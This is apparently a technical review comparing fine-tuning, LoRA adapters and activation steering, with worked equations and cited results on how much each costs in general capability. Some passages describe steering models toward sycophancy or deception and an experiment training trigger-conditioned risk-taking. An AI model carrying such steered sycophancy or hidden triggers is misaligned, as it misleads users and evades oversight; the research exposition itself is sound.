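# The capability cost of weight updates and activation steering at equal behavioral strength

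## Fine-tuning, LoRA adapters and steering vectors, and why steering is thought to be cheaper

Developers often want to change how a trained language model behaves without building a new model, for example so that it refuses fewer harmless requests or stops flattering its users. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that is trained while the original weights stay fixed. Activation steering also leaves the weights alone, and instead changes the model's intermediate calculations each time it runs. Many researchers think steering has the fewest drawbacks, mainly because they expect it to do less harm to the model's other abilities. That expectation is hard to check because the methods seldom change behavior by the same amount.

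### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Sycophancy is the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented Llama 2 Chat, an open chat model from Meta, with the opinion that people should eat only dessert for all meals, and asked what it thought. A sycophantic model agrees, while a less sycophantic one mentions how much sugar that diet contains.

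To produce either reply, the model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, the list has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers along a path that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

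The weights are the numbers inside the layers, most of them arranged in matrices that multiply the incoming vector. They are set during training and then stay the same for every question. The activations are the vectors the model computes as it processes a question, one for each token at each layer, so they differ from question to question. Because the residual stream is a running sum, adding another vector to it is the same kind of operation the layers already perform.

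### Three ways to make the model less sycophantic

In full fine-tuning, the developer collects questions and the answers a less sycophantic model would give. The training program measures how probable the model makes each answer and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to raise that probability. It changes the weights slightly in that direction and repeats. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the original weights plus the accumulated change. ΔΦ has one entry per weight, or 175 billion for GPT-3. The procedure doesn't restrict the effects of this change to sycophancy. A weight that matters for flattery may also matter for arithmetic, and further training can make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting.

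Hu and colleagues devised the LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) so that developers would not have to store a whole new model for every task. They keep a weight matrix W fixed and train a second matrix, BA, to add to it. For an input x the layer then computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those into a full-length output. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. At rank 1, every change lies along the same line, and only its size and sign vary with the input. A small rank greatly reduces the number of values to train. A GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical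 to the original, and training then changes only A and B. Afterwards the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it by computing W + BA once and using the sum as the new weight matrix.

A steering vector involves no new weight matrix at all. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper on image generators, defines it as a constant vector added to a model's activations at run time. At a chosen layer, the activation h of each token becomes

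$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where v is the steering vector and c is the steering coefficient, which sets its strength. If v points towards sycophancy, a positive c makes the model more sycophantic, a negative c makes it less so, and at c = 0 the original model is back. The same paper describes a rank-1 LoRA adapter as a steering vector whose size depends on the input, so the methods are closer relatives than the contrast between weights and activations suggests.

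### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to subtract a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on an opposed prompt. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Activation Addition*, using activations from one layer of GPT-2-XL and a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". A vector from a single pair is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, a method they called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA).

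For sycophancy they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one sycophantic answer and one that was not, labeled A and B. The model processed every question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter. At a chosen layer L they took the activation at that letter in both runs, subtracted one from the other, and averaged:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \left[a_L(p,c_p) - a_L(p,c_n)\right]$$

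Here D is the set of questions, p is a question, c_p and c_n are the two answer letters, and a_L is the activation at layer L. Both runs contain the same question, so subtracting cancels most of what the activations encode about its topic and wording, leaving mainly the difference between answering sycophantically and not. Panickssery and colleagues then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. At layer 13 of the 7-billion-weight model, Llama 2 Chat called the dessert diet a great idea with a coefficient of 2, but declined to recommend one with a coefficient of −2, citing sugar, calories and fat. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts the same method as simple and well supported.

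Researchers can also train a steering vector by gradient descent, as they would train weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) placed one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze all the original weights. The model attempted each math problem several times, and the training program rewarded every correct final answer and used the rewards to update the vectors. Because "steering" can mean either a few minutes of subtraction or a full reinforcement-learning run, a claim about how much compute it takes or how much capability it sacrifices may not hold for both.

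### The target behavior and everything else

The target behavior is whatever the developer set out to change. Its strength needs a stated measure on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in making the vector or training the weights. For sycophancy this could be the probability that the model gives to the sycophantic answer on new questions. General capability covers the unrelated things the model should still be able to do, and the capability cost of an intervention is the fall in performance on those, relative to the unmodified model. Five measures recur in this research:

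- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), tests knowledge and problem solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), has about 8,500 grade-school math problems that take several steps to solve.
- ARC is a set of 7,787 grade-school science questions, divided into an easy and a challenge set, that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues published in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018).
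- HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), tests common sense: the model has to choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday event.
- Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, and lower is better.

### The claim

In an early argument for steering, Turner and colleagues wrote in their 2023 abstract that Activation Addition "preserves off-target model performance" and takes "far less compute and implementation effort compared to finetuning or RLHF" (fine-tuning driven by human feedback). They reasoned that a single gradient update can change every weight in a model, while an added vector changes none. They also speculated that steering could make models safer with very little loss of capability.

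The idea is still current. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates methods of adapting language models on several criteria, three of which match the usual argument for steering. A plus marks a commonly demonstrated strength and a minus a known limitation.

| Method | Spares unrelated abilities | Easy to reverse | Needs little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | − | − | − |
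| LoRA adapter | mixed | + | mixed |
| Steering, vector from differences | + | + | + |
| Steering, trained | + | + | mixed |

Adding storage to the last column gives the claim that steering causes less capability loss than changing the weights, is easier to undo, and needs less data and storage.

Steering's advantages in reversibility and storage follow largely from how the methods work, and LoRA shares much of them. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from a merged matrix recovers the original. They also cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A single steering vector for the same model would take up about 25 kilobytes, though few developers would notice the difference. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes steering as often needing an order of magnitude fewer parameters than weight-based adapters. It is less clear whether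 steering needs less data. Turner and colleagues could find a usable prompt pair with as few as two samples, but Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions per behavior and fine-tuned on the same sets, so steering had no data advantage in their experiment.

Leaving the weights unchanged does not guarantee that steering preserves a model's capabilities. A model computes its answers from its activations, and a vector added at every token enters all later calculations, including those for questions unrelated to flattery. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand when large coefficients damage capabilities. They tested GPT-2-XL on 29,774 factual sentences with a vector that made it talk about weddings, and the vector hardly affected its answers. This is good evidence about one vector at one strength, but they compared the steered model with the unsteered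 one, so the test could not show that fine-tuning would have damaged capabilities more.

### Why default settings cannot test it

Ostermann and colleagues assembled their ratings from separate papers. They gave steering a plus based partly on MMLU losses of 2–4% under CAA, and full fine-tuning a minus based partly on studies of forgetting. Those studies did not set out to produce the same behavior at the same strength. Ostermann and colleagues describe the ratings as "indicative rather than definitive" and call for systematic comparisons with fine-tuning.

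Panickssery and colleagues did apply both methods to the same model and the same behaviors, which makes their figures a good place to see the difficulty. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model for one pass over the data, with a learning rate they did not optimize. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the unmodified model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.69. Steering with a coefficient of −1 brought this down to 0.54, and fine-tuning against sycophancy brought it down to 0.29. If the fine-tuned model had then done worse on MMLU, nobody could have told whether weight changes are costly or whether a larger change in behavior is. (Their MMLU results cover only steering.)

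Which method looks stronger also depends on the measure. When GPT-4 rated free-text answers for sycophancy from 0 to 10, the order reversed. Steering lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.26, while fine-tuning left it at 0.58, though these scores are all near the bottom of the scale, so there was little room to improve. Fine-tuning *towards* sycophancy failed, reaching only 44% accuracy on the held-out questions, while the same settings reached 100% for three other behaviors.

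The same coefficient also doesn't always produce the same behavioral strength, even within steering. Panickssery and colleagues scaled their vectors to a common length across behaviors. In the 13-billion-weight model, moving the coefficient from −1 to 1 raised the score for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, from 0.45 to 0.83, but raised the score for sycophancy only from 0.56 to 0.60. They also limited the range of coefficients after finding that larger ones made the text worse, which partly explains the small loss of capability they report.

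Even inside that range, the capability loss was not always small relative to the behavioral effect. Subtracting the sycophancy vector from the larger model lowered its sycophancy score by 0.07 and its MMLU score by 0.05, from 0.63 to 0.58. The MMLU questions in this version had only two options, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the drop removed more than a third of the model's margin over chance. Neither figure is precise, because the sycophancy test had 50 questions and the MMLU test had 570. When the vector was added instead, the MMLU score was slightly higher than without steering.

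A more recent comparison, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), avoids part of the problem. It compares LoRA with SKOP, a steering method that acts inside the attention layers, on making Llama 3.1 8B more truthful. With the same small sets of examples, LoRA improved truthfulness less than SKOP and reduced performance more on four benchmarks of general usefulness, so a stronger effect on truthfulness can't explain LoRA's larger losses. A poor choice of learning rate, rank or training length could explain them, since any of these can leave a model both badly trained and damaged, and the paper presents LoRA as a reference point, not an exhaustive test of fine-tuning.

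To test the first part of the claim fairly, the experimenter therefore needs to tune every method to the same behavioral strength before measuring how much each one reduces capability. In the sycophancy example, the experimenter could make the coefficient more negative until the steered model also scores 0.29, if it can reach that score, or stop the fine-tuning early at 0.54, and then give both models the same MMLU questions.

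## How a steering vector, a LoRA adapter and a weight change are related mathematically

One equation covers all three methods. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the linear layers that do much of the work in a language model. Each one multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. An intervention can change the matrix, the bias or both, so the layer's output becomes

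$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

ΔW and Δb are the changes, and the coefficients m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Subtracting the original output, Wh + b, leaves what the intervention adds to the activation:

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

The first term contains h, so it varies with the token and prompt, while the second term is the same for every input.

Fine-tuning can change both W and b. LoRA changes only W, by a low-rank matrix BA. A steering vector changes only b, because adding cv to a layer's output gives the same result as replacing b with b + cv. (Many recent models have no biases, in which case steering in effect gives them one.)

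Developers normally use a weight change at full strength, with m₁ = 1, but they can scale it up or down like a steering vector. Xu and colleagues did this to plot each method's tradeoff between the target behavior and coherent output.

Steering is exactly equivalent to a bias change only under two conditions. First, the vector must be added at every token, as a bias is, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added theirs only after the user's prompt. Second, the layer's output must be added to the residual stream unchanged. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that a trained bias usually acts before the output joins the stream, and a steering vector acts after. The order doesn't affect a plain sum, but some models, including Google's Gemma 3, rescale the output before adding it.

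### A rank-1 adapter adds one direction in varying amounts

At rank 1, B is a single column u and A is a single row aᵀ, so

$$BAh = u\,(a^\top h)$$

The product aᵀh is a number that is large when the input points along a and zero when the input is at right angles to a. The adapter therefore acts as a steering vector u whose size depends on the input. An adapter of rank r adds up r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, in which the rows of A detect something in the input and the matching columns of B supply the directions to add.

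A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the difference. Let b = 0 and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The steering vector is Δb = (−1, 0). The rank-1 adapter has the same direction, u = (−1, 0), and a = (1, 0), so it reads the first entry of the input. The full weight change is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With every coefficient set to 1, the outputs are:

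| Input | Original | Steering vector | Rank-1 adapter | Full weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 5) |
| (3, −1) | (6, 2) | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

The vector subtracts 1 on all three inputs, while the adapter subtracts 1 on the first, 3 on the second and nothing on the third. The full weight change moves each output in a different direction.

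Sinii and colleagues found that their trained vectors fell short of training the full model. They suspected this was partly because the same vector is added at every token, so they also tried rank-4 adapters, which can add something different at each token.

### What steering can reproduce inside a gated MLP

In a single linear layer the effects simply add up, but a transformer also contains nonlinear steps. Each of its blocks has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out how far steering can imitate a weight change in the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

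$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

W_g and W_u each map the activation to a longer vector. The nonlinear function φ acts on each entry, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so one vector scales the entries of the other. W_d then maps the result back to the original length. We call the long vector in the brackets m, which is unrelated to the coefficients m₁ and m₂.

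For small changes, a first-order expansion keeps the effects that are proportional to the change and drops the squares and products. Changing the three weight matrices shifts the MLP's output by

$$\Delta y_{\text{weights}} \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\,p \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + q \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\,\big]$$

Adding Δh to the MLP's input shifts it by

$$\Delta y_{\text{steering}} \approx W_d\big[\,p \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + q \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\,\big]$$

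Here p = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h and q = φ(W_g h) in both lines. The square brackets match if a single Δh satisfies both W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. The second line has no term corresponding to (ΔW_d)m, which changes how the MLP writes its result back into the residual stream, because steering at the input leaves W_d unchanged.

Adila and Cooper write in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that matching the full update is very hard, if not impossible. This is mostly because the match must hold for every token. W_d usually has more columns than rows and can produce an output in any direction, so a suitable Δh may well exist for a single token, but a fixed vector or simple rule that works for all tokens is much less likely to exist.

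Steering after the MLP avoids the problem because the adapter can add to the output directly. But the block's output is the sum of the MLP's output and the residual stream that bypasses it, and an adapter that reads only the MLP's output can't respond to the residual stream. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's share was only 40–70% of the total magnitude. If W_d is zero, the MLP always outputs zero and the adapter can only add a constant. An adapter placed after the whole block can read both parts.

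The argument for steering after the block applies only to adapters that depend on the input. A fixed vector is the same for every input, so adding it just before or just after the sum gives the same result.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* tests adapters of that kind. At the end of every block, the activation becomes

$$h' = h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

where W₁ reduces h to eight numbers and W₂ expands them again. The main results leave out φ, which makes the new activation (I + W₂W₁)h. In terms of the affine form, this is a low-rank change to a matrix, so it resembles LoRA more than a steering vector. Averaged over six benchmarks, including GSM8K and the harder half of ARC, these adapters came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on four models of 1 to 8 billion weights, with about 0.04% of the trainable parameters (0.02% for the largest model). LoRA, with roughly ten times as many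 parameters as the adapters, trailed full fine-tuning by about 2 points on the two smallest models and slightly beat it on the two larger ones.

With the same number of parameters, ReFT, an earlier steering method with a more constrained adapter, had average gaps of 6.5 and 10.9 points on the two smallest models. The location of the intervention may explain much of that difference. But the new adapters also differ from ReFT's in form, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments do not fully separate the effect of location from the effect of form.

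The same experiments include true fixed vectors, trained by gradient descent like the adapters. They did noticeably worse than the rank-8 adapters. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points:

| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank-1 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

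Some losses are larger than the averages. On ListOps, which tests long nested calculations, the fixed vectors left Qwen 11.8 points behind. The first column, rather than the 0.2–0.9% result, is the relevant evidence for steering vectors. All these figures are accuracies on the tasks the adapters and vectors were trained on. They show how well steering can learn a task, but the paper did not study broader side effects.

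### Functions that only one method can express

Steering and weight changes do not have the same range of possible effects, even when they reach similar accuracy. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proves this for a simplified block that adds x to a weighted function of x. To see why in one dimension, let the block compute x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. This block leaves −1 unchanged and turns 1 into 2.

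A change to the output weights rescales F alone, giving x + αF(x). It can produce any output for the input 1, but the output for −1 is always −1. A linear adapter after the block rescales the whole sum, giving β(x + F(x)), so it can change both outputs but the second is always −2 times the first. A fixed vector, which the proof does not cover, adds the same amount to both outputs. Each method can produce a pair of outputs that the other two cannot: −1 and 5 for the weight change (with α = 4), −2 and 4 for the adapter (with β = 2), and 0 and 3 for the vector. Together, the weight change and the adapter can produce any pair whose first output is not 0.

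The proof assumes that training leaves F unchanged. Real fine-tuning also changes the weights inside F, and real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the limits are less strict in practice. LoRA and steering adapters trained together learned nearly the same directions, and combining them gained little. Forcing them into perpendicular directions improved results by up to 3.8%, and this constrained combination was best or tied for best in five of nine pairs of model and task. The two methods seem to contribute different things, but the practical difference is modest and uneven.

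### How much trained adapters use their input

If every input in the two-dimensional example had a first entry close to 1, the adapter would add roughly (−1, 0) each time and be practically indistinguishable from the steering vector. An adapter can vary what it adds with the input, but training may not make it do so.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) checked this on tasks where a model must infer something its training data only implies. In one task, the data gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities, and the model had to identify the city. In another, the model learned to always take the risky option, or always the safe one, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In a third, it saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and had to say what the function did.

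In one experiment, researchers trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and compared the vectors these added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They computed the cosine similarity of each of the 780 pairs of vectors, ignoring its sign, so that 1 means the same line and 0 means a right angle. Nearly all the values were close to 1. The adapters could have used 64 independent directions but used about one, even on the unrelated passage. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the amount added along that direction could still vary with the input, as it does in any rank-1 adapter.

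Replacing the adapter with a constant vector is a stronger test. Vectors averaged from the adapter's outputs matched the adapter in early layers on the function task, but were more variable and generalized less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues added them only at chosen tokens, such as the city's code name, which gave the vectors some of the selectivity that an adapter would have to learn.

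The exception was a fourth task, in which the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The experimenters left this task out of their analysis of directions, and neither adapters nor vectors passed its test of whether the model could report having a trigger. But a vector added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, produced the right conditional behavior on nearly all new examples. Early evidence suggests that this works through attention. The vector seems to change which earlier tokens the last token draws information from, and the trigger supplies the relevant information only when it is present. The effect disappeared when the experimenters restored the original attention queries, which control this selection.

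A fixed change can produce behavior that depends on the prompt, because the rest of the model still processes the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* found the same on a larger scale in image generators. Fixed vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gains from reinforcement learning in six models, although each prompt asked for different words or objects.

Other adapters appear to use their input. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. It recovered 73–90% of what full fine-tuning gained on three math and science benchmarks. The amounts it added varied from token to token in recognizable ways. One component responded to the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders,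 and another to single-letter variables in math. When Ward and colleagues used the adapter's directions as steering vectors, the results were inconclusive, and noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation magnitude.

The breadth of the training data also seems to matter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on random web text. They averaged the difference in activations over 10,000 samples at each of the first five tokens. Adding that average as a steering vector made the models write text resembling their fine-tuning data, so training had left a constant shift even on unrelated text. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. The adapters that Wang and colleagues studied also came from narrow training, so their result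 may not extend to a model trained on many kinds of data.

### Turning an adapter into a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert adapters into vectors deliberately. They multiply the adapter by a strength s, so the weights are W + sΔW, and treat the activation at a chosen layer as a function of s. For a prompt x and a small s,

$$h(x,s) \approx h(x,0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0)$$

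The derivative is a vector that gives the direction and speed at which the activation starts to move as the adapter is turned up from zero. It differs between prompts, so they average it over M of them:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x_i,0)$$

Adding sv at that layer is then ordinary steering. To combine several behaviors, they add the vectors from several adapters.

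This approximation introduces two errors. The first comes from treating the activation as linear in s when it may curve. The bound on this error is proportional to the second derivatives and to s², so doubling the strength s can quadruple the error. The second comes from using one average derivative for all prompts. Its mean square is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the data and Q is an upper bound on how fast the derivative changes from one input to another.

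The two-dimensional adapter has no curvature, so all its error comes from averaging. Its derivatives on the three inputs are (−1, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 0), which average to about (−1.33, 0). This average is too strong for the first and third inputs and too weak for the second. The mean squared error is about 1.56, well below the bound of 6.5 (L² is 13 and Q is 1).

Kunda and colleagues trained adapters to make three models use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, alone and in combination. They also developed a way of merging adapters that keeps both errors small. A classifier then measured how often each behavior appeared when it should:

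| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

At one layer, the converted vectors averaged 46.4% across the models, compared with 27.4% for Contrastive Activation Addition. So a vector converted from an adapter can work better than one computed from contrasting examples. The conversion still loses much of the behavior, and using every layer closed most of the gap on only one model.

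A different fixed vector might avoid some of that loss. In the image generators, vectors averaged from the trained models' activations recovered only 12% to 79% of the gains, far less than vectors fitted to reproduce those models' outputs. For text rendering, nearly all of the fitted vector's benefit came from its component perpendicular to the averaged vector. For one measure of human preference, the averaged vector pointed in roughly the right direction but was too short, and lengthening it raised the recovered share of the gain from 61% to 79%. Kunda and colleagues applied each vector at strength 1, so a larger coefficient might have recovered some of the missing behavior.

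### Why "weight-free" does not mean cheaper

"Weight-free" describes where a developer stores a change and when the model applies it. If a steering vector acts at every token, the developer could add it to the stored bias instead and get a model that computes the same function. The change would then count as a weight update, but the model would answer every MMLU question as the steered model does, so the loss of capability would be the same.

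The capability loss depends on what the change adds to activations on unrelated prompts and on how later layers respond. A fixed vector has a disadvantage here because it adds the same amount for every input, while an adapter can learn to add nothing for some inputs, as the rank-1 adapter did for (0, 1). Training doesn't guarantee that an adapter will learn this, and the adapters that Wang and colleagues examined still added their direction on the passage about Trafalgar.

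Minder and colleagues found signs that such a constant shift does harm. In three models that had learned false facts, they replaced each activation's component along the shift with its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three, and predictions on unrelated text got better in two. In the third, a small Gemma model, replacing activations along other directions also disrupted the model, so the result is hard to interpret. In the other two, some of the damage from the weight change came from the part that worked like a steering vector. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the shift but sometimes weakened what the model learned.

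Steering could also reduce capability less than a weight update, because a vector has far fewer numbers to adjust than a weight matrix, which leaves less room to overfit or to disturb several abilities at once. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which effect is larger, so only measurements can show whether steering preserves more capability.

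## Which behaviors a steering vector can produce as strongly as training can

To compare how much weight updates and activation steering reduce capability at equal behavioral strength, an experimenter needs a strength that both methods can reach. Fixed vectors can bring out most of the math ability that reinforcement learning does, but so far they do poorly at making a model imitate Marie Curie. The strength a vector can reach depends on how the experimenter made it as well as on the behavior.

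### Math after reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights and two Llama models with 8 billion, on either GSM8K or MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They trained each model three times: once with every weight trainable, once with only a rank-4 LoRA adapter, and once with only one vector per layer. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, the usual way for such models to mark a final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, averaged over eight attempts at each of 500 test problems from the dataset the model was trained on.

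| Model | Dataset | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
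| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors tied with full fine-tuning in one row and beat it by 7 points in another. Sinii and colleagues attribute such wins to the regularizing effect of training so few parameters. But they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning may have performed worse than it could have in those cases.

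The paper also tests each model on the dataset it had not trained on, which makes 16 comparisons in all. The vectors fell more than 4 points short of full fine-tuning in eight of them. LoRA beat the vectors in all eight but caught up with full fine-tuning in only one, so the paper's claim that LoRA always closes the gap is too strong.

The scores near zero before training probably have more to do with how these models answer than with their arithmetic. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), supports this. It trained a single vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector closed over half the gap to full training, and its main effect was to make the model start its reply with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.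 Adding "Step" to prompts for Llama worked less well.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, extended the comparison to science, code and instruction following, on models of up to 14 billion weights. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then trained fixed vectors in the original model to make it imitate the trained one. With one vector at each of 16 layers, the original model recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks.

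The vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that had not come from reinforcement learning on the same model, and in some settings they failed completely. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and vectors performed about equally when teacher and student were similar, but when the two differed a lot, full fine-tuning did best and vectors worst. Cai and colleagues suggest that a larger difference requires corrections that depend more on the input.

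A similar limit appeared near the model's output, where fixed vectors did poorly and few layers remain to turn a constant shift into different effects on different prompts. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not. So a vector can fall short because of the layer where it is applied, even if a vector at an earlier layer could produce the behavior.

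### Image generators and new faces

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compares familiar abilities with new content in image and video generators. Fixed vectors recovered at least 90% of the reinforcement-learning gain in six image models, 89.8% in one video model and 111.9% in another. The share can exceed 100% because the experimenters fitted the vectors to the trained model's predictions, without using the reward.

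Reinforcement learning on the vectors alone produced 104.6% of ordinary reinforcement learning's gain in writing legible text in images, and 103.6% of its gain on a score that predicts human preferences. Raters showed no clear preference between the two sets of images. So for these two targets, an experimenter could match the two methods at the full strength of the weight update.

Fixed vectors imitated trained weight changes better than random weight changes of roughly similar effect. The fitted vectors removed 69–87% of the mismatch in predictions for the trained changes and 33–44% for the random ones.

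Steering vectors did not fully match supervised fine-tuning on new subjects, however. The experimenters invented six people, generated ten pictures of each, and trained a LoRA adapter on each person using DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject. They then fitted steering vectors, and separately a smaller LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors, to imitate each adapter. As measured by a face-recognition model, the vectors recovered 68–83% of the original adapter's gain in likeness, and the smaller LoRA recovered 81–91%. The smaller LoRA did better than the vectors for all six people.

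For four other subjects, including toys and cartoon-like characters, the shares were 73–95% for vectors and 94–100% for the small LoRA. The vectors reproduced the general appearance but lost details such as the painted face of a toy cat. The LoRA's advantage can't come from having more parameters, so the most likely reason is its ability to respond to the input. After reinforcement learning, by contrast, a same-size LoRA had no detectable advantage in most models and did worse in one.

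### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a vector for each behavior at layer 15 from 200 contrasting examples, rather than training it. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the model's replies showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. Their methods include fine-tuning, but they report no results for it, so their paper only lets us compare steering with a prompt that tells the same model who to be.

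| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but did worse than prompting for capital letters.

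Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply factual knowledge. However, the same model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt told it whom to imitate, which suggests that it already had the knowledge and the vector didn't bring it out. A trained vector, or vectors at several layers, might do better.

Their ranking of the other categories is also uncertain. When they varied the coefficient, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower, which is nearly the reverse of the table's order. Public figures came last in both rankings. As the coefficient increased, the behavior scores rose and then fell while the text became less coherent, so increasing the coefficient can't always bring a behavior to a target strength.

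### Letting the strength vary with the input

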